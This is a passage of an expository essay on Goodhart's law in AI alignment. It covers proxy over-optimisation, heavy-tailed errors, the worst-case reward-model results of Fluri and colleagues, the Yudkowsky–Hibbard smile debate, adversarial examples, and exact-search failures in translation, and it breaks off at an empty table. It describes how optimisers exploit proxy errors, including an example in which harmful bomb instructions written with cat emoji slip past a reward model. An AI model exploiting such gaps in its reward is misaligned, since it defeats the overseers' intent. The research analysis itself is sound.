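That conclusion depends on the errors being unrelated to the values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the two to be correlated. If their covariance is c, the factor for very high scores becomes (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c). They assume that the values vary more than the errors do, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If Var(X) is 1, Var(Z) is 4 and c is −1.5, so that the proxy tends to overrate bad options, the factor is −0.25 and higher scores mean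 lower value.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction for the disappointment. The analyst states in advance how true values are distributed and how large the errors tend to be, and replaces each estimate with the average true value of options that would receive that estimate. In the normal case, this means multiplying by the factor above. If every option has the same error variance, the correction removes the bias from the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. If the variances differ, it can also improve the choice. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Plan A has an estimate of 4 from a rough study with an error variance of 3, and plan B has an estimate of 3 from a careful study with an error variance of 0.5. The corrected values are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the analyst should choose B.

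### One fault in ten thousand

The same model can also include a rare fault. Ordinary options have V = X + Z, with X and Z both standard normal, so their scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. One option in 10,000 instead scores V = 20 but has a true value of −1, slightly worse than a typical option.

Best-of-n returns a faulty option whenever the n draws include one, because no ordinary option will realistically score 20. For n = 1,000, the chance that the draws include no fault is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%. In that case the winner is the best of 1,000 ordinary options. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winner's V averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58, and its U averages half of that, 2.29. The overall average is 0.905 × 2.29 + 0.095 × (−1) = 1.98. The same calculation gives the other rows:

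| n | Chance that the draws include a fault | Average U if they do not | Average V of the winner | Average U of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.77 | 3.7 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.29 | 6.1 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.72 | 14.6 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3.10 | 20.0 | −1.00 |

At 100,000 draws, the result is worse than a single random draw. U peaks at about 2.0 near 650 draws, when there is only a 6% chance that the draws include a fault. A developer who tried the system at that setting would usually see the best results so far and no sign of trouble.

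The fault also barely changes ordinary measures of accuracy. Across the whole population, the correlation between V and U is 0.707 without the faulty options and 0.699 with them. The average size of the proxy's error is about 0.80, of which the faulty options contribute 0.002. Halving the ordinary noise would nearly halve the average error but would not prevent the disaster, because a faulty option would still win every large search. Removing the fault would prevent the disaster but reduce the average error by only about 0.3%.

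The fault is harmful because it scores above everything else. If it scored 3 instead of 20, a search of 10,000 draws would almost never choose it, since the best ordinary option would score about 5.4. A proxy can make many mistakes of that kind without harming the person who uses it. Underrating a good option also does little harm, as long as the search finds others nearly as good.

The Bayesian correction doesn't help an analyst who has the wrong error model. Suppose the analyst knows about the ordinary noise but not about the fault, and so halves every score. The faulty option's score falls from 20 to 10, and the best ordinary option's falls from 5.4 to 2.7. The faulty option still ranks first, with a forecast of 10 even after the correction and an actual value of −1. An analyst who knew that only faulty options score 20 would lower the forecast to −1 and reject the option.

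Someone who knows the form of a measure's errors can correct for them, even when they are very large. Demski and Garrabrant describe a measure that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal chance, while true values have a standard deviation of only 1. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, and a score of −8 means a true value of 2. This correction recovers nearly all the information, although the ranking by raw score is badly wrong.

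Demski and Garrabrant see two obstacles to using this correction generally. The calculation is often too demanding to carry out, and its result is trustworthy only if the analyst's assumptions fit the world well enough. They add that optimisation makes the second obstacle worse. A system that searches for proposals that look good under a particular set of assumptions will tend to find proposals for which those assumptions are wrong, so the corrected score is itself only a proxy.

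### Why the tails matter

A fault at exactly 20 is artificial, but the same reversal can happen with errors that vary smoothly. It depends on how quickly large errors become rare. To see why, compare an option truly worth 1 with an option truly worth 0, and suppose that people accept only options whose proxy score clears some bar. The worthless option needs an error one point larger to get in. How much of a disadvantage that is depends on the distribution of errors. The table gives the number of times more likely the good option is to clear the bar:

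| Bar | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors have a mean of 1. The power-law errors are always at least 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability x^−2.5, which makes them heavy-tailed. With normal errors, the larger an error already is, the less likely it is to be a further point larger, so raising the threshold favours the good option more and more. With exponential errors, that likelihood is the same however large the error already is, so the good option's advantage stays constant. With power-law errors, an error that is already very large could easily have been slightly larger, so the advantage shrinks towards nothing as the threshold rises.

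El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors independent of them. With exponential errors, the average true value of the accepted options rises to a plateau as the bar for acceptance gets stricter. The plateau is 0.58 for errors that average 1 and 0.90 for errors that average 0.1. With power-law errors, the average true value rises and then falls back to 0.5, the same as for a random choice.

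El-Mhamdi and Hoang also roughly estimate how early heavy-tailed errors can cause trouble, using the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true value across all options. Accepting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is about the top half. For 0.99 it is the top 14%, and accepting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are alarming because few real proxies reach a correlation of 0.99, but they do not hold for every heavy-tailed error. In one example where the true values also followed a power law, accepting fewer options became counterproductive only at about one in four million, whereas the estimate for errors of that size is one in 256.

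The harm comes when the errors have a heavier tail than the true values. Heavy-tailed true values can remove the problem. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, a very high score probably reflects a high true value, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between V and U among the top scorers then approaches 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes into regimes by what happens as the bar rises without limit:

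| Regime | What happens to U | A case where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises towards its maximum, though the correlation between V and U among the top scorers fades to zero | Values and errors both normal, with values varying more |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed values, with independent heavy-tailed errors |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed values, with heavy-tailed errors that are largest for bad options |

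The fading correlation in the benign regime is less serious than it sounds, because the highest-scoring options are all still good. The correlation fades because their scores are too similar to explain much of the remaining difference in value.

The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when V and U become negatively correlated among the top scorers, which happens even with independent power-law errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when U falls to its minimum. The difference matters in practice because, when errors are independent of values, over-optimising wastes the effort and ends near the average option. The result is worse than average, as in the rare-fault example, only if the largest errors belong to bad options.

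Both papers show that this can happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average U of the accepted options falls without limit as the bar rises, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. The errors have slightly heavier tails for worse options, so a high enough bar favours them. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a huge error is most likely for options with a true value near zero, the lowest possible. The average true value then falls roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where m is the bar, η is the smallest possible error, and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a bar of 10, this is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The *lighter* tail gives the worse outcome here because a huge error is then even stronger evidence that the option is worthless. How bad the outcome is therefore depends on which options have the large errors,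 as well as on how heavy the tail is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy assumes that users resist this drift ten times as strongly as they really do. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the candidates was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew the candidates' settings from a heavy-tailed distribution. They did not specify how the errors would be distributed, but the errors also appeared to be heavy-tailed. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

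Researchers disagree about how often the harmful conditions hold in practice. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the favourable outcomes require narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their claim about the breaking point is well supported, since its position depends on rare errors that ordinary testing misses. Their claim about the default is weaker, because the theorems show what follows from each kind of tail but not which kind a given reward model has. Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are.

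### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on comparisons like those in its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a good result on this test guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

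Fluri and colleagues call a training distribution *safe* if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it, the policy that maximises the modelled reward has a regret below L. They measure error as a share of the true reward's range. A distribution that gives every possible action in every situation some probability is always safe if ε is small enough, but the allowed error is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. If that combination makes up a billionth of the data and the regret must stay below 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error below about 7 parts in 100 billion, even under the most favourable assumptions. They also show that no analysis could relax this bound by more than a factor of √2.

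For a fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the things it does together make up less than ε of the training data. The proof uses a reward model that gives the highest possible reward to everything this bad policy does and is exactly right about everything else. The model is wrong on less than ε of the data, so its average error is below ε. But the bad policy scores at least as well as any other under this model, so an optimiser may return it.

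Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model was trained on many harmful answers and learned to score them low, but almost none of them had a cat emoji in place of every space. The model could score such answers highly without noticeably raising its training error. If it did, a policy that found these high scores would give harmful answers in that style.

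Collecting more varied data may not solve this. Fluri and colleagues show that every training distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies, where ε is the allowed error, and no two of them ever do the same thing. The probabilities in a distribution cannot add up to more than 1, so what some of these policies do must have very little probability. If the allowed error is 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough to make every distribution unsafe. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, provided that every prompt has some bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

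Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts, and a reward model that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in twenty languages may well penalise them when they include emoji. Fluri and colleagues leave open how far their result explains the failures observed in deployed chatbots, and call it only "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

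The reply limits what the theorem can predict, but a developer relying on a low average error still needs another reason to trust the reward model on rare cases. Fluri and colleagues derive an exact test of whether a distribution is safe when there is no penalty on the policy, but the test requires the true reward function, and a developer who had that would not need a proxy. In practice, the developer's trust has to rest on how the reward model generalises beyond the examples it has seen.

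## Will a concept learned from examples hold in cases nobody has seen?

Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued about this question in 2006. They disagreed about a proposal to train one machine to recognise what makes people happy, then use its output to reward a more capable machine. Christiano and colleagues used a closely similar method more than a decade later to train a simulated robot on human comparisons.

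In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. He preferred this to rules because he thought laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He also warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

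In a draft book chapter in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, if powerful enough, would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected, and the two argued on public mailing lists that June. Yudkowsky made his case most fully in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008).

### Two rules that fit the same labels

In the essay, a machine learns the concept of a smile from eleven labelled examples. It later becomes far more intelligent and meets eleven new cases, including galaxies, factories that build things molecule by molecule, and two molecular smiley faces. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

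| Cases | Training label | Rule 1: smiling people | Rule 2: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 frowns, cats, boats and cars | No | No | No |
| 1 new smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| 8 new frowns, cats, galaxies and factories | None | No | No |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | None | Yes or no? Rule 1 gives no | Yes |

The rules agree on all eleven training examples, so the labels give no reason to prefer one to the other. The training labels are logically compatible with all 2,048 ways of sorting the eleven new cases into two groups. Studying the new cases more closely doesn't help, because nothing in an image marks it as a good or bad example. The right answer depends on what the person who chose the labels wanted.

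Which rule the machine adopts therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky uses black-and-white images 256 pixels square to show how much learning depends on this bias. There are 2^65,536 such images, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. Each label halves the number of ways that remain, so labels alone would identify a single rule only after someone had labelled every possible image.

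The number of possible rules does not matter if the learning method reliably prefers the one people have in mind. The same count applies to cats and dogs, which neural networks classify accurately in photographs they have never seen. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also requires that a machine's inductive bias differ from ours in the cases that matter.

Yudkowsky argues that people draw the boundaries of a concept according to what they want it for. Someone who wants to make people happy immediately rejects a molecular smiley face as a smile, but someone sorting artworks may say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. A machine without the values behind these judgements might draw the boundary elsewhere. New technology also creates cases that people have not settled. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was long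 disputed. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether withdrawing her life support was murder, because nobody labelling them would have had to consider the question.

Yudkowsky also tells a story about the US Army that may not be true, and he says he never managed to trace it to an original source. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story illustrates why testing on held-out examples is not enough, because the second 100 photographs came from the same collection as the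 first and had the same fault.

### Hibbard's answer

In his first email, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and that molecular smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called it a contradiction that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny picture from a human face. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the dispute and attributes similar doubts to several later critics.

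Yudkowsky (2006) replied that distinguishing two things is different from classifying them correctly. Any computer can distinguish a photograph of a tank from one of a forest by comparing the pixels. It could also distinguish a smiling person from a molecular smiley face and still classify both as smiles. A neural network the size of a planet, trained on the tank photographs, would have learned to recognise the weather, as the small one did.

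Yudkowsky added in his earlier email that a machine does not get to inspect its own code and hand it back if the programmers have made a mistake. This seems to answer the charge of contradiction well, at least for the 2001 design. In that design, a relatively simple machine learns to recognise happiness, and engineers then fix the result in place. The more intelligent machine could understand that its designers meant something else, but its rewards would still come from the fixed recogniser.

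Hibbard had already changed the design, however, and asked Yudkowsky to judge the new version. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to behave, and its reward would be human happiness as judged by the first. Hibbard also suggested giving unhappiness more weight than happiness, and continuing to count people after death as maximally unhappy so that killing unhappy people would not improve the score.

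Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. A machine that learns from agreement has to recognise agreement, and it learns that concept from examples too. It might make molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of molecular smiley faces. He also argued that corrections would come too late. While the machine is weak, it cannot make such things, so nobody labels them as mistakes. Once it can make them in vast numbers, they outweigh any objections from people. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) adds that the early period would look like experimental confirmation, because the machine would be making real people smile.

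In his last email, Hibbard argued that people constantly rely on shared classifications and understand one another well enough. He said a sufficiently intelligent machine, rewarded for agreeing with people, would learn the human consensus wherever one existed, and people clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. This argument is stronger than his first because the 2004 machine, unlike the tank classifier, keeps receiving new labels, so it is rewarded for learning what people would say about unfamiliar cases.

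But the argument leaves out how people would correct a mistake before the machine acted on it. The design is also partly circular, because it counts only the agreement of those the machine already classifies as human. If the machine wrongly classified something else as human, that thing's approval would count too.

Hibbard continued to believe that machines should learn human values from data. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that people cannot adequately describe their values in any set of rules. By then he was affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the institute where Yudkowsky worked during their exchange, and the book credits Yudkowsky as a leader in warning about badly specified goals. It also proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values of people at another, so that, in principle, a machine would gain nothing by changing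 people until they approved of what it had done.

### A correct concept of a smile can still be the wrong goal

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also argues that optimising for smiles would end in disaster even if the machine recognised them without error. The machine could learn exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles and reject everything else, including molecular smiley faces. If it were powerful enough, it could still fix people's faces in permanent smiles and mass-produce copies. The harm would come from everything the proxy leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

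Hibbard could fairly answer that he wanted machines to value happiness and treated expressions only as evidence of it. But if almost all the happy-looking faces in the training data belong to happy people, "is happy" and "looks happy" fit the labels equally well, and the machine could learn either. Voices and body language would add evidence, but people can fake those too.

Even a perfect concept of happiness might not be enough. Hibbard's rule about the dead is meant to correct one fault he had noticed, but others could remain if people also value things such as friendship or knowing the truth for their own sake. Better recognition of happiness can answer Yudkowsky's first claim, but it does not affect the second.

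### Generated faces look like faces

Progress in neural networks has made the first claim less convincing than it was in 2008. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, summarises an argument from Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Image generators easily produce realistic human faces. A programmer describing a face by hand might forget the nostrils, but a network trained on photographs does not. Davis adds that language models put English adjectives in the conventional order, with size before colour, although nobody had to program the rule. If networks learn concepts this complicated without leaving out something important, they might learn human values too.

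One of Yudkowsky's own comparisons, about chess, has also turned out to be weak. He mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, but strong chess programs now use neural networks to evaluate positions, usually combined with search. Quintin Pope, another critic, estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5% in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He set out to answer Yudkowsky's specific arguments because he thought optimists too rarely did so.

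The main reply to the argument from faces is that generating a typical example is a different task from finding the example with the highest score. An image generator turns random noise into pictures that resemble its training data. Given the most probable noise, the face generator StyleGAN2 produces an ordinary face. This shows that the network has learned what faces usually look like, but it does not test what a search would find if it looked for the image that a face classifier rated most highly. Earlier programs that altered images to increase a network's response often produced strange, dreamlike pictures.

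The distinction matters because Hibbard's machine uses its concept of happiness as a score to raise. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning use a reward model in the same way, though they optimise it to different degrees. A defender of Grace's argument can answer that developers don't have to build systems that search for the highest score, and could instead build a planner that works more like an image generator, producing realistic plans and using the score only to steer among them. But a good face is a typical face, whereas a good solution to a new problem may be unlike anything in the training data. Staying close to typical plans could then rule out the best ones along with the disastrous ones. The argument from faces is therefore much stronger for systems that mostly imitate than for systems that search hard for a high score.

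### What a search finds in an image classifier

Image classifiers show how large the gap between typical and selected cases can be. An *adversarial example* is an input that looks ordinary to people but has been altered to make a network misclassify it. Davis explains that the calculation used to train a network also makes these examples easy to find. In training, it shows how to change each of the network's parameters to reduce errors, but it can also show how to change each pixel of an image to increase them.

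A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to change a classifier's output. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about 0.04. The classifier is therefore very sensitive to deliberately chosen changes, even though random noise barely affects it.

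In an experiment Davis describes, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on data simple enough for them to know the correct answer everywhere. The network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random ones. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that cut through the spheres in places, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side. Random testing almost never finds such points, but a search for errors can.

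Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that many adversarial examples rely on real patterns in the data. Davis illustrates their experiment with pictures of birds altered slightly so that a network classifies them as bicycles, and pictures of bicycles altered so that it classifies them as birds. A new network is trained on the altered birds labelled as bicycles and the altered bicycles labelled as birds, yet it classifies unaltered pictures of both well. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify real birds and bicycles, even though people don't notice them.

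This is close to what Yudkowsky's argument requires. A rule based on what people see and a rule based on patterns they don't notice agree on ordinary photographs but disagree on altered ones, and the network had partly learned the second rule. On molecular smiley faces, though, Hibbard now looks closer to the truth. One reader of *Magical Categories* asked a modern language model about them, and it did not mistake them for real smiles. This is some evidence that networks can learn the human category well enough to apply it to an example they once seemed likely to get wrong. It does not show that a score based on the same knowledge would remain reliable under a search for its errors, since the model was only answering a question about a case that people had already written about.

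### Can training make a learned concept robust?

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about this in a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes. Yudkowsky expected networks trained in the usual way to keep "weird squiggles" in their learned boundaries. He thought that a powerful intelligence could find these squiggles and that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. He expected that *adversarial training* would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

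Adversarial training, as developed by Madry and colleagues, repeatedly searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. When they attacked a network trained this way on handwritten digits, the successful attacks no longer looked like random noise. To turn a 9 into a 4 or a 7, for example, the attack removed part of the loop, roughly as a person would.

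Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist small alterations to photographs, then searched for larger ones that would change the classifiers' answers. The largest alterations were less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two photographs in the collection. They also changed the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random alterations of the same size had no effect. The classifiers had learned to depend on features that people also use.

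Network size may also help. Most people identify an object by its shape when its shape and surface texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Commenters on Davis's essay cited a very large image model that came closer to human behaviour than any earlier model, going by shape 87% of the time compared with 96% for people. The commenters disagreed about whether the model's size was the cause, and noted that such models still had adversarial examples.

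Davis, who does not claim to be an expert, concluded in 2024 that removing the squiggles might be feasible after all. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on small alterations to images, and it favours Christiano's side of the disagreement. But Davis also notes that Madry and colleagues' networks remained vulnerable to some other kinds of attack.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to human values, as one commenter on the essay pointed out. It needs a limit on what the attacker may change and a correct label for each altered case. With photographs, researchers can assume that a picture of a bird still shows a bird after a tiny change to its pixels. Plans have no equally obvious measure of a small change, since altering one step can turn a good plan into a terrible one. A powerful optimiser may also propose plans that are nothing like the training examples. Someone would then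 have to label those plans correctly, and Gaziv and colleagues' experiment suggests that carefully chosen changes can mislead people too.

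## What happens when an approximate search is made exact?

Researchers can rarely say what a perfect search would return, because there are usually too many possible outputs to find the one with the highest score. Machine translation is an exception. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the highest-scoring translation of each sentence in a large test set. This let them replace an approximate optimiser with an exact one without changing the model or its scores.

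A neural translation model writes one token at a time. Given the source sentence x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a marker that ends the sentence. The score of a whole translation y is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

log P(y | x) = Σ_j log P(y_j | y_1, …, y_{j−1}, x)

This log-probability is the proxy V, and the quality of the translation is the true objective U. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe, so working systems search approximately. Greedy search takes the most probable next token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial translations (ten in Beam-10), extends each with every possible token, and again keeps the most probable. Both can miss the most probable translation if its opening words are improbable.

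### How the exact search works

Every probability the model assigns is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each added token lowers the score. If the first token has probability 0.5, the score is −0.69. If the second has probability 0.4, the score falls to −1.61, and no later token can raise it.

Stahlberg and Byrne begin with beam search, which finds a complete translation that scores, say, −9. They then search depth-first, following one translation to its end before backing up to try alternatives. When a partial translation falls below −9, the search discards it and all its continuations, because adding words can only lower the score. If the search finds a complete translation that scores −8, −8 becomes the new threshold. The search ends when no branches remain. The surviving translation provably has the highest score, because every other one either scored lower when complete or began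 with words that already scored too low.

They tested this on 2,169 English sentences, which a standard model translated into German, and measured quality with BLEU. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and short phrases (up to four words) also occur in a human reference translation, and reduces the score if the output is shorter than the reference. It runs from 0 to 100. BLEU is itself a crude proxy that gives no credit for a good synonym, but the result did not depend on fine distinctions:

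| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Best-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam-10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Moving from greedy search to beam-10 improved the translations, but exact search ruined them, because the highest-scoring translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Quality had already begun to decline with wider beams, which produced translations that were too short. Even beam-100 missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences.

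Three other systems had the same fault, giving their highest score to the empty translation for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. The strongest system did so least often. In the standard model, the fault was most common for long sentences, and above 40 tokens the highest-scoring translation was almost always empty. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", and found this highly unsatisfactory.

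### Correcting for length

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show how an empty translation can score highest. They gave a Chinese–English model a headline about a bombing in Thailand. The empty translation scored −7.91, a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", scored −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. If the model chose outputs at random according to their probabilities, it would almost never produce the empty translation. But it spreads the rest of the probability over so many possible wordings that each is less likely than the empty translation.

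A common correction is *length normalisation*, which divides the log-probability by the length of the translation. In the Thai example, the empty translation consists only of the end marker, so its score stays at −7.91. The 12-token translation averages −0.80 per token and now scores much higher.

This correction breaks the rule that scores only fall, since a longer translation can have a better average. Stahlberg and Byrne got round the problem by finding the best translation of each length separately, up to 1.2 times the length of the source. The search was much slower, and they stopped it on any sentence that took more than a day. Their results cover 48.3% of the test set:

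| Search | BLEU without normalisation | BLEU with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam-10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam-30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Normalisation raised the length of the exact translations from 74% of the reference length to 103%. Because exact search still scored only 36.4, against 37.0 for plain beam-10, Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the correction does not fix the underlying fault in the model. The right-hand column suggests a more favourable reading, because exact search does as well as beam search, though no better, once both use the corrected score. Searching more thoroughly then no longer does any harm. The correction does lower beam-10's score by 0.7 points. These sentences also seem to have been easier than average, since beam-10 scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the whole set.

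A cruder correction worked less well. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the translations that exact search chose were only slightly longer than that. The rule excluded the empty translation, but many others that were too short remained. When they fixed the length to that of the human reference, exact search scored 37.9, better than beam search. A working system would not know that length, so the method isn't usable, but it shows that exact search can produce good translations from the same probabilities once something else sets the length.

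### Is the model at fault, or the search for its top output?

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the fault may lie in looking for the single most probable translation at all. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for six language directions. Among sentences like those in the training data, between 7.2% and 29.1% got an empty translation at least once, depending on the direction, and those sentences got it about once in the 1,000 draws. The random translations also matched human ones fairly well in length and word choice, and more closely than beam search output did.

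Like the rare fault in the earlier example, the empty translation hardly affects the model's typical output, but a thorough search finds it. A model can describe human translations well overall even when its most probable output is useless.

Eikema and Aziz proposed *minimum Bayes risk decoding* instead. The system draws a set of translations from the model, compares each with all the others using a similarity metric, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it scores badly. With 30 draws, this method averaged 28.8 on the metric METEOR across their test sets, compared with 28.6 for beam search. It did better for Nepali and Sinhala overall but clearly worse between English and German (34.4 against 37.1). The comparison also favours the new method, because Eikema and Aziz used METEOR both to select its translations and to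 score them.

Yoshida and colleagues agree that a bad top output need not mean a bad model, and they show that even a perfect model can have one. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a share ε of the training examples contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a bad output is the most probable only if ε is above one third. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts and still 10 bad ones, a bad output is the most probable if ε is above about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, sampling from a perfect model almost never produces a bad abstract, but the model's most probable abstract is bad.

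This explains why the problem is worst for long sentences. They have more acceptable translations, so each one gets a smaller share of the probability. Yoshida and colleagues found the same pattern in a general language model, LLaMA-7B, whose most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. When it was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. Versions trained to follow instructions had empty top outputs less often (16% and 7.7%), but they had other faults, such as repeating part of the prompt.

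Unlike Eikema and Aziz, Yoshida and colleagues think searching for a top output is still worthwhile if the search excludes the known faults. When translations were fixed at a length of 12 tokens or fewer, the top ones were nearly always fluent unless the length was too short. But fixing the length would not stop LLaMA-7B from repeating its prompt, so someone has to know what the faults are before the search can exclude them.

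Removing the visible fault can also leave less visible ones. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that a change to the training data cut empty top translations from 64.7% of sentences to 0.93%. They warn against treating this as proof of a nearly perfect model, because counting empty translations tests only the top output. Standard models ranked their ten most probable translations of each sentence about as well as chance, but ranked 200 randomly drawn translations much better than chance. The proxy could separate good translations from bad ones in general, but it was almost useless for choosing among its most probable translations, which are the ones an exact optimiser selects from.

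These results all concern a model's probabilities, not preference scores. Developers train a translation model to predict what human translators write, without asking people whether they prefer a translation to a blank page. A reward model trained on comparisons would probably learn very quickly to score blank answers low. The experiments show how badly an exact search can turn out when a proxy gives its highest score to a bad output, but they don't show that preference scores have this fault.

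### Training against a score fitted to human ratings

BLEURT is much closer to a reward model than BLEU is, and it agrees better with human raters. It is a neural network that compares a translation with a human reference, and it was trained on people's ratings of translation quality. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested what happens when a system optimises BLEURT and five other metrics.

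They first trained translation models in the usual way on human translations. In a second stage, the model proposed 12 translations of each sentence, the metric scored them against the reference, and training made the high-scoring ones more probable. This is an approximate search, but it can move the model a long way from where it started. For English to German, the scores had changed as follows when the optimised metric reached its peak:

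| Metric optimised | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
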